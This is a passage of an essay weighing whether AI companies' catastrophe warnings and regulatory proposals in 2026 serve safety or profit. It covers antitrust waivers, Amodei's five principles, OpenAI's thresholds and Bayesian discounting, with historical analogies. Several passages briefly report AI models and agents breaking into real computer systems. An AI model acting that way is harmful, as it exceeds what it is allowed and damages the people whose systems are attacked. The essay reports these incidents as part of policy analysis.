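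The companies might need a waiver because the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Suppose two companies each spend $10 billion a year on a new model, mainly to stop the other from taking their customers. If both skip a year, each saves $10 billion without losing customers, and their safety researchers get an extra year. Companies could make this agreement as a cartel or out of sincere concern for safety, so the agreement alone can't show which it is.

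If AI companies agreed to slow development, customers would get slower improvement and perhaps higher prices. Developers outside the agreement could carry on, and the companies in the lead would worry less about losing it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it, and objects to letting the industry police itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies also worried that an exemption would strengthen the largest companies.

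In a post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Amodei and Altman to "go ahead" and slow down. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were themselves the frontier, so they didn't need anyone's permission and should stop pretending they needed to "form a cartel." He added that the companies had selfish reasons to be careful, since they could be liable for a damaging cyberattack and customers want reliable products.

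Both companies slowed down a little without a waiver. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic postponed the start of training its next model from November to January. This supports Sacks's view that they didn't need permission for short delays. It also counts against his suspicion that the idea was a bid for regulation, because they accepted delays to their own work before getting any regulation. But Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, and a company that waited that long alone would probably lose its lead.

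AI companies face a real legal risk if they coordinate a slowdown. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 20, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company over an alleged agreement to slow AI, using the executives' own public statements as evidence. Whether an antitrust waiver would mostly serve safety or profits depends on its terms. A waiver would be much less useful to a cartel if it covered only safety tests and the timing of training, expired after a fixed period and required a government official at every meeting. Amodei wrote that it would help to have the government mediate or at least enable the discussions.

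### Amodei's five principles

In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November essay, he proposed five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

- Companies would assess a model's risks before they begin training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or approved outsiders would test models and audit companies.
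- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees.
- Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safeguards had not kept up with its abilities.

Start-ups far from the frontier would be exempt from all five rules. Anthropic would find some of them easier to follow than its rivals would, because it already assesses the risks of internal use and has evaluators in its offices. Critics doubt that these evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that METR received some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. It also reports that Anthropic is paying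 the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. The payments to Accenture are the greater worry, because Accenture could lose $200 million a year by displeasing Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and it has severely criticized Anthropic's risk report.

The waiting period is harder to explain as a way to help Anthropic. The company has begun a trial in which it waits 14 days after training a model, but only if the model advances the frontier. If a law also applied only to such models, the leader would have to wait up to 90 days while a company a few months behind kept working. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the leader could lose much of its advantage. METR estimates that AI accounts for most of the recent speedup at Anthropic, which suggests that the wait would set Anthropic back more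 than most companies.

Another part of the essay does favor Amodei. He wants the United States to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off Chinese companies' remote access to data centers, and act against distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he argues that a larger American lead would leave companies room to be careful. The measures would also hurt the Chinese developers who compete with Anthropic, which would make Amodei both a Baptist and a bootlegger in Yandle's terms.

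Critics had noticed that the September essay said nothing about product liability, which costs a company more as its products do more damage. In November, Amodei wrote that obeying safety rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz strongly agreed with him about liability and state laws, but doubted that the tests and risk reports would effectively constrain companies.

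Politics may explain part of the change since October. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and that an NBC exit poll found AI and data centers weighed heavily on the choices of more than half of voters. A company that expected a stricter law would have reason to propose one it could accept. The alternatives included a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Casar's reply to Amodei that laws are better than blog posts. Amodei's plan would burden companies much more than having no federal law, but much less than Casar's bill.

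### OpenAI's capability limits

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. They suggested in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that a company should have to show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass each of a series of thresholds. Brockman had already helped fund a super PAC that fought AI regulation.

OpenAI wants to base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that consistently gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. If it improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4, so a lower score is better. The limits would burden only the few companies whose models score best, and would exempt start-ups and most open models.

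Using perplexity as the measure could help some frontier companies more than others. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company that improved its models' reasoning could therefore make them much more capable without reaching the next threshold. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI does recommend using other tests alongside perplexity.

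The plan isn't yet detailed enough to tell whether it favors OpenAI. It leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do, so for now the company gives up almost nothing. OpenAI gave up more when it paused in September, though a series of security incidents had given it other reasons to stop.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Companies could also benefit if talk of extinction kept lawmakers from dealing with the harm AI already does, such as spreading false information, invading privacy and treating some groups unfairly. This would be easier to get than a licensing system, since lawmakers would only need to focus on something else. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers who study these harms accuse people worried about extinction of hijacking the conversation.

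Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, put this complaint into a form that people can test:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion toward future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
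2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harm AI does today.

There is little evidence that warnings of extinction bring AI companies investment or political influence. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Technology executives were already powerful, and companies in other industries have usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047, which aimed to prevent AI catastrophes.

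The second premise depends on the assumption that attention to one risk must reduce attention to others. Swoboda and colleagues reply that worry about extinction can make people more interested in AI's other risks, and that rules on current systems may reduce both kinds of risk. They concede that some trade-offs are likely. For example, a developer might spend time removing biased text from training data, which would do little to prevent an AI takeover.

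One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. The paper's evidence about politicians is also thin. Newsom's deepfake laws show that he had time for present harms, but they don't show how much more he might have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. The paper's account of politicians and executives is also out of date. Congress is now considering a major bill aimed at catastrophic risk, which makes one of the four effects more plausible. But executives now favour self-regulation less, and Amodei wrote in November that nobody should trust it as a complete solution.

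Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms, as the argument requires. They ran three online experiments in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, reported its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits, then asked how worried they were about different risks. The headlines about catastrophe did not make people less worried about immediate harms.

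Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms to begin with. Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so the result can't simply reflect the kind of person who reads about extinction. The study's main weakness is that people read a few headlines once, whereas the distraction argument is about years of news coverage. Someone can also stay worried about privacy but give less money to privacy campaigns.

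The distraction argument applies more directly to lawmakers, who have time to debate only a limited number of bills. State legislators don't seem to have neglected present harms. The technology trade group CCIA counted 131 AI bills enacted by states in 2025, and few apart from SB 53 were mainly about catastrophes from frontier models. The greatest threat to such laws that year was the proposed ten-year ban on state regulation, and Sacks, who thought the fear of AI was overblown, supported it.

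Warnings could still win AI companies a favourable law if Congress regulated catastrophic risk and in return stopped states from regulating everything else about AI. The original FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws on frontier AI but left states free to protect children. Trahan, the Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, said in November that she would rewrite it so that stronger state laws survived.

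## How much a commercial motive should count against a warning

AI companies gain from at least some of their warnings, if only in publicity, but that alone doesn't disprove the danger. Some critics conclude that it does. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy, which means rejecting a claim because of where it came from.

In *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), the philosopher of science Maarten Boudry gives the example of Nazi Germany, which was the first country to ban smoking in public and whose scientists were among the first to find that smoking causes cancer. When Western countries later considered similar bans, the tobacco industry was quick to mention the Nazis, even though smoking causes cancer no matter who discovered it.

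An unreliable source can still be right. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, uses the example of the Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions. People who trust it have no good reason for their beliefs, yet about half of those beliefs will be true. To conclude from its source that a belief is probably false, we would have to show that the source is "anti-reliable", meaning wrong more often than right. Such sources are rare, though Klement suggests a teenager determined to believe the opposite of whatever their parents believe. An executive who warns about AI to make money is different from that teenager, because a true warning can also be profitable.

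The source of a claim still matters when we can't check it ourselves. Boudry points out that someone might believe there is no largest prime number because they were drunk or had bet money on it, but their reasons stop mattering once they have the proof. But if a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and we learn that he has delusions of persecution, we are right to stop taking him seriously, even though the CIA could be listening. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Genetic Fallacy* makes a similar point about a chess computer, whose moves we trust because we know how it chooses them, even though we can't check all its calculations. Nobody has a proof that AI will or won't kill everyone, and most people can't examine an unreleased model, so they have to decide whom to believe.

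Pointing to a commercial motive is also a fair reply to one common argument for the warnings, that people who build AI would hardly say it might kill everyone unless it were true. This argument assumes that the danger best explains why they believe in it. Klement thinks a critic can legitimately answer with a better explanation, and profit might be one. A better explanation would defeat the argument, but it would not show that AI is safe.

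### What an interested warning is worth

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, judges an opinion's value as evidence by comparing how likely the speaker would be to hold it if it were true and if it were false. This comparison is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule.

Suppose an AI company would warn of catastrophe 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it weren't, because warnings bring publicity either way. Its warning multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5. An expert with nothing to gain might also warn 90 percent of the time if the danger were real, but only 10 percent of the time if it weren't. That expert's warning multiplies the odds by 9. The table starts from a 5 percent chance that the danger is real, or odds of 1 to 19.

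| Who gives the warning | Would warn if the danger were real | Would warn if it weren't | Odds multiplied by | 5 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested expert | 90% | 10% | 9 | 32% |
| AI company | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7% |
| Company that cares only about publicity | 90% | 90% | 1 | 5% |

The warning in the last row provides no evidence about whether AI is dangerous, which leaves the other evidence. For AI, that means tests by outsiders, the break-ins of 2026, and the opinions of scientists who own no shares in AI companies. Exposing the company's motive can't take the estimate below 5 percent unless the company is more likely to warn when AI is safe than when it is dangerous.

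These percentages are invented, and the 60 percent is the one that critics and defenders of the companies would argue about. Other companies' behavior gives a rough idea of what it should be. Microsoft and Meta also have a great deal to gain from AI, yet Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was not at all worried about machines as capable as people, and Mark Zuckerberg has been dismissive too. That suggests 60 percent is too high for the industry as a whole. It may still be about right for companies that, unlike Microsoft and Meta, needed to raise enormous sums from investors.

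A motive can affect people's judgment without making them lie. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs. Researchers reached unfavorable conclusions in 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations, but in only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Drug companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked promising, which would explain part of the gap without bias. Still, a reader who knows only who paid for a study can use that to help judge how far to trust it.

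Goldman also worries about biases shared by a whole field. Researchers may habitually exaggerate their evidence to outsiders because they compete for funding. AI safety researchers raise money too, so even the expert in the first row may be hard to find.

Having more people give the same warning strengthens it less than we might expect. Ten independent warnings that each multiplied the odds by 1.5 would together multiply them by about 58, raising a probability of 5 percent to 75 percent. But people who work together, read the same papers and own shares in the same company are not independent. Goldman shows that a second person's agreement adds nothing if that person would be just as likely to agree with the first when the first was wrong. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle isn't true in general because, for instance, followers may have had good reasons for choosing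 whom to follow. Either way, a letter signed by 1,171 employees is much weaker evidence than 1,171 separate investigations. Agreement among columnists who call the warnings marketing is also weaker evidence than separate investigations would be, since some of them quote one another.

### People who profit from reassurance

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told CBS in September 2026 that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending by 2030. He said the people predicting it "must be doing it for ulterior reasons," but that he didn't know what their motives were (Hong, 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*).

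Huang's motive is easier to identify. Eastern Eye's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says there is a zero per cent chance* reports that demand for Nvidia's chips had helped push the company's value to around $5.3 trillion. Suppose the head of such a company would reassure the public 95 percent of the time if AI were safe and 80 percent of the time if it were dangerous. His reassurance would then multiply the odds of danger by 80 ÷ 95, or about 0.84, and lower a 5 percent estimate of the danger to about 4 percent. Someone who heard both him and the AI company would end up at about 6 percent.

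Huang replied that Nvidia's success and value depend on customers using AI safely. This gives him a reason to care about accidents that would quickly hurt sales, but much less reason to talk about a danger that might not appear for years, since a slowdown would cost Nvidia money immediately.

Huang sounded less certain a few weeks earlier. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that he had said AI labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. That remark was conditional, but it went against Nvidia's interests, so it deserves more weight than his later reassurance. Hong (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* that by October Nvidia was itself stepping in to prevent further breaches by AI agents.

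None of this makes Huang wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also thought a catastrophe by 2030 very unlikely, so he may be nearly right about that date. He also said the AI companies were really asking for relief from existing laws. Dario Amodei had in fact asked for an antitrust waiver, which anyone can check without trusting Huang.

The same discount applies to what investors in AI companies say. Andreessen Horowitz, for example, invests in AI start-ups and has helped fund a campaign against strict regulation. Thierer quotes the economist Julian Simon, who noticed that special-interest groups warned of shortages of timber or clean air, but that nobody had "the same stake" in saying things would be fine. With AI, some of the richest companies in the world have that stake.

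Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks whether our situation is hopeless when all the experts may be biased or have interests that differ from ours. It would be much worse if they all had the same interests. Since they don't, we can pay most attention to what people say against their own interests, and to claims that someone on the other side has tried to refute.

### How other sellers have talked about danger

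Companies whose products might hurt people have usually played down the danger. In January 1954 American tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, saying there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in 2023 that Exxon's own scientists had predicted global warming accurately from the late 1970s, while the company publicly stressed how uncertain the science was.

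Newport wants AI companies to behave like normal consumer companies, which explain their products' benefits and say they don't intend to cause catastrophic harm. One of his readers objected that oil companies had known about a grave danger and hidden it. Cigarette makers could have given the assurance Newport wants, so we would learn little about AI from it.

Airlines avoid the subject of danger even though flying is very safe. By the 1930s they had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements (Gioino, 2026, *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*). Anthropic, by contrast, ran a television commercial that Sam Altman said he thought was satire. It opened on a burning house and went on to show facial recognition and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked whether people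 could trust AI.

Unlike the cheerful commercials AI companies usually run, this one shows that at least one company thought danger could help its image. Gioino thinks talk of safety reassures engineers, corporate buyers and investors but makes the public more afraid of the whole industry. She cites polls showing widespread distrust of AI, though they don't measure how much of it came from Anthropic's warnings.

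Companies that sell protection have the opposite habit. In early 1992, reporters learned of Michelangelo, a computer virus that would wipe the hard disks of infected machines on March 6. John McAfee made national headlines by saying as many as five million computers might have it. Quittner (1992) noted in *Software Hard Sell* that some news reports did not mention that McAfee ran a leading antivirus company. The retailer Egghead said its sales of antivirus software rose 3,000 percent.

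When the day came, the virus hit two of AT&T's 250,000 computers, according to Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us*. McAfee's company, which had 12 employees, went public later that year and raised $42 million.

McAfee said that reporters had misquoted him and that giving free advice had cost his company money. Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee & Michelangelo* reports that a former colleague remembered him saying the number could be 5,000 or five million and that nobody could know. It also cites an estimate by another antivirus seller, Alan Solomon, that the virus brought down 5,000 to 10,000 machines that day. Some owners had removed it beforehand, perhaps because of the warnings, so the comparison with five million isn't exact. The headlines were still probably wrong by a huge margin, but the virus was real, and even McAfee's critics admitted that his software worked.

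Consultants had a similar incentive to talk up the year 2000 bug. One of them, in AgileConnection's *The Y2K Bust*, called the scare "a profitable venture" and fear "a great motivator." Computerworld reported that the research company IDC later estimated the world had overspent by $70 billion, which its chief research officer called a "hype tax." That was 12 to 23 percent of Gartner's estimates of the total repair cost, so IDC was claiming that the problem had been exaggerated, not invented. Basil Logan, who led New Zealand's preparations, thought the $70 billion estimate was wrong. He told the New Zealand Herald's Barton that IDC had relied on countries such as Bulgaria and Vietnam, which depended much less on technology.

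Martyn Thomas led the consulting firm Deloitte's international work on the Y2K bug. Thomas (2017) recalled that people came to suspect "rapacious consultants" had invented it, and that manufacturers had gone along with it to sell new equipment. He defends the repairs, but he was paid for them, so we should discount his defense as we would have discounted a consultant's warning in 1998.

The economist John Quiggin asked why so few people had been skeptical at the time. In *The misallocation of scepticism* (Crooked Timber, 2006), he suggested that the scare threatened no powerful interests, while consultants and computer companies stood to gain, though he didn't think this fully explained it. Warnings about AI face much stronger opposition. Nvidia, Meta and many investors would lose money if governments overreacted, and they can afford to look for mistakes in the warnings.

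Thierer writes that a handful of the companies selling web filters and age checks exaggerated online dangers and then presented their own product as a complete solution. During the MySpace scare, companies lobbied for age-check laws while experts were still questioning whether the checks worked.

### Apple's "weapon"

Apple's advertising for the Power Mac G4 is the clearest case of a company using danger to make its product look powerful. When the computer went on sale in 1999, it was fast enough to fall under American export controls. Freethink's *When the Mac was a “munition”* reports that Steve Jobs announced Apple could not export it to over 50 countries. A television commercial showed the computer surrounded by tanks and said the government had classified it as a weapon. It ended by calling PCs with rival Pentium chips "harmless," according to Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold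 from the export ban on Power Mac G4*.

The government had never called the Power Mac G4 a weapon. TechJunkie's *Was Apple’s 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* explains that the export rules also covered civilian products that could help a foreign military, and that the Clinton administration had already decided to raise the speed limit for computers before the G4 went on sale. The new limit took effect in January 2000. In the meantime, Apple boasted about the restriction and said it wanted the government to lift it.

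Apple's commercial supports the idea that danger can imply capability, although nobody has shown how many computers it helped sell. Apple could joke about tanks because no customer was afraid of a Mac. If companies boasted of danger only when their products were harmless, and kept quiet when they had something to hide, a warning would be evidence of safety, which would make it anti-reliable in Klement's sense. OpenAI and Anthropic don't fit that pattern, because they were still warning the public after their models had broken into real computer systems.

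### Selling both the hazard and the protection

AI companies make the product they say is dangerous, which gives them a reason to play down some of its dangers, as cigarette makers had. They also sell some of the protection, as McAfee did, which gives them a reason to exaggerate other dangers. Such a company gains if people fear AI in general, or its rivals' AI, but trust the model it is selling today.

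We should treat a company's assurances about its own models much as we would treat a cigarette maker's assurances about cigarettes. Examples include Anthropic's report that its models posed little risk of catastrophe and its letter to Congress blaming the break-ins on a misconfiguration. METR agreed with the report's conclusion but found its evidence inadequate, and this is a reason to have outside reviews.

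We should discount AI companies' warnings about cyberattacks as we would McAfee's. Altman compared Anthropic's handling of Mythos to selling a bomb shelter and added that "fear-based marketing" was probably the most effective way to justify keeping control of AI in the hands of a few companies, according to Neowin. But once a program's maintainers have confirmed a flaw that Mythos found, Anthropic's motive for reporting it no longer matters.

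Warnings of extinction differ from warnings about cyberattacks because nobody has a product that prevents extinction. McAfee would have sold less software if he had said it couldn't stop the virus, and Evan Hubinger made a similar admission when he said Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. A reputation for being careful can still bring Anthropic customers, which is a reason to discount its warnings of extinction, though probably by less than its warnings about cyberattacks.

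Admissions of failure are usually more credible than warnings or reassurance, but some are also boasts. When a company reveals that its model broke into someone else's computers, it is also telling customers how capable the model is, much as Apple did with its tank advertisement. Anthropic had no such commercial reason to reveal that it had told Claude a test was a simulation when the test was connected to the real internet.
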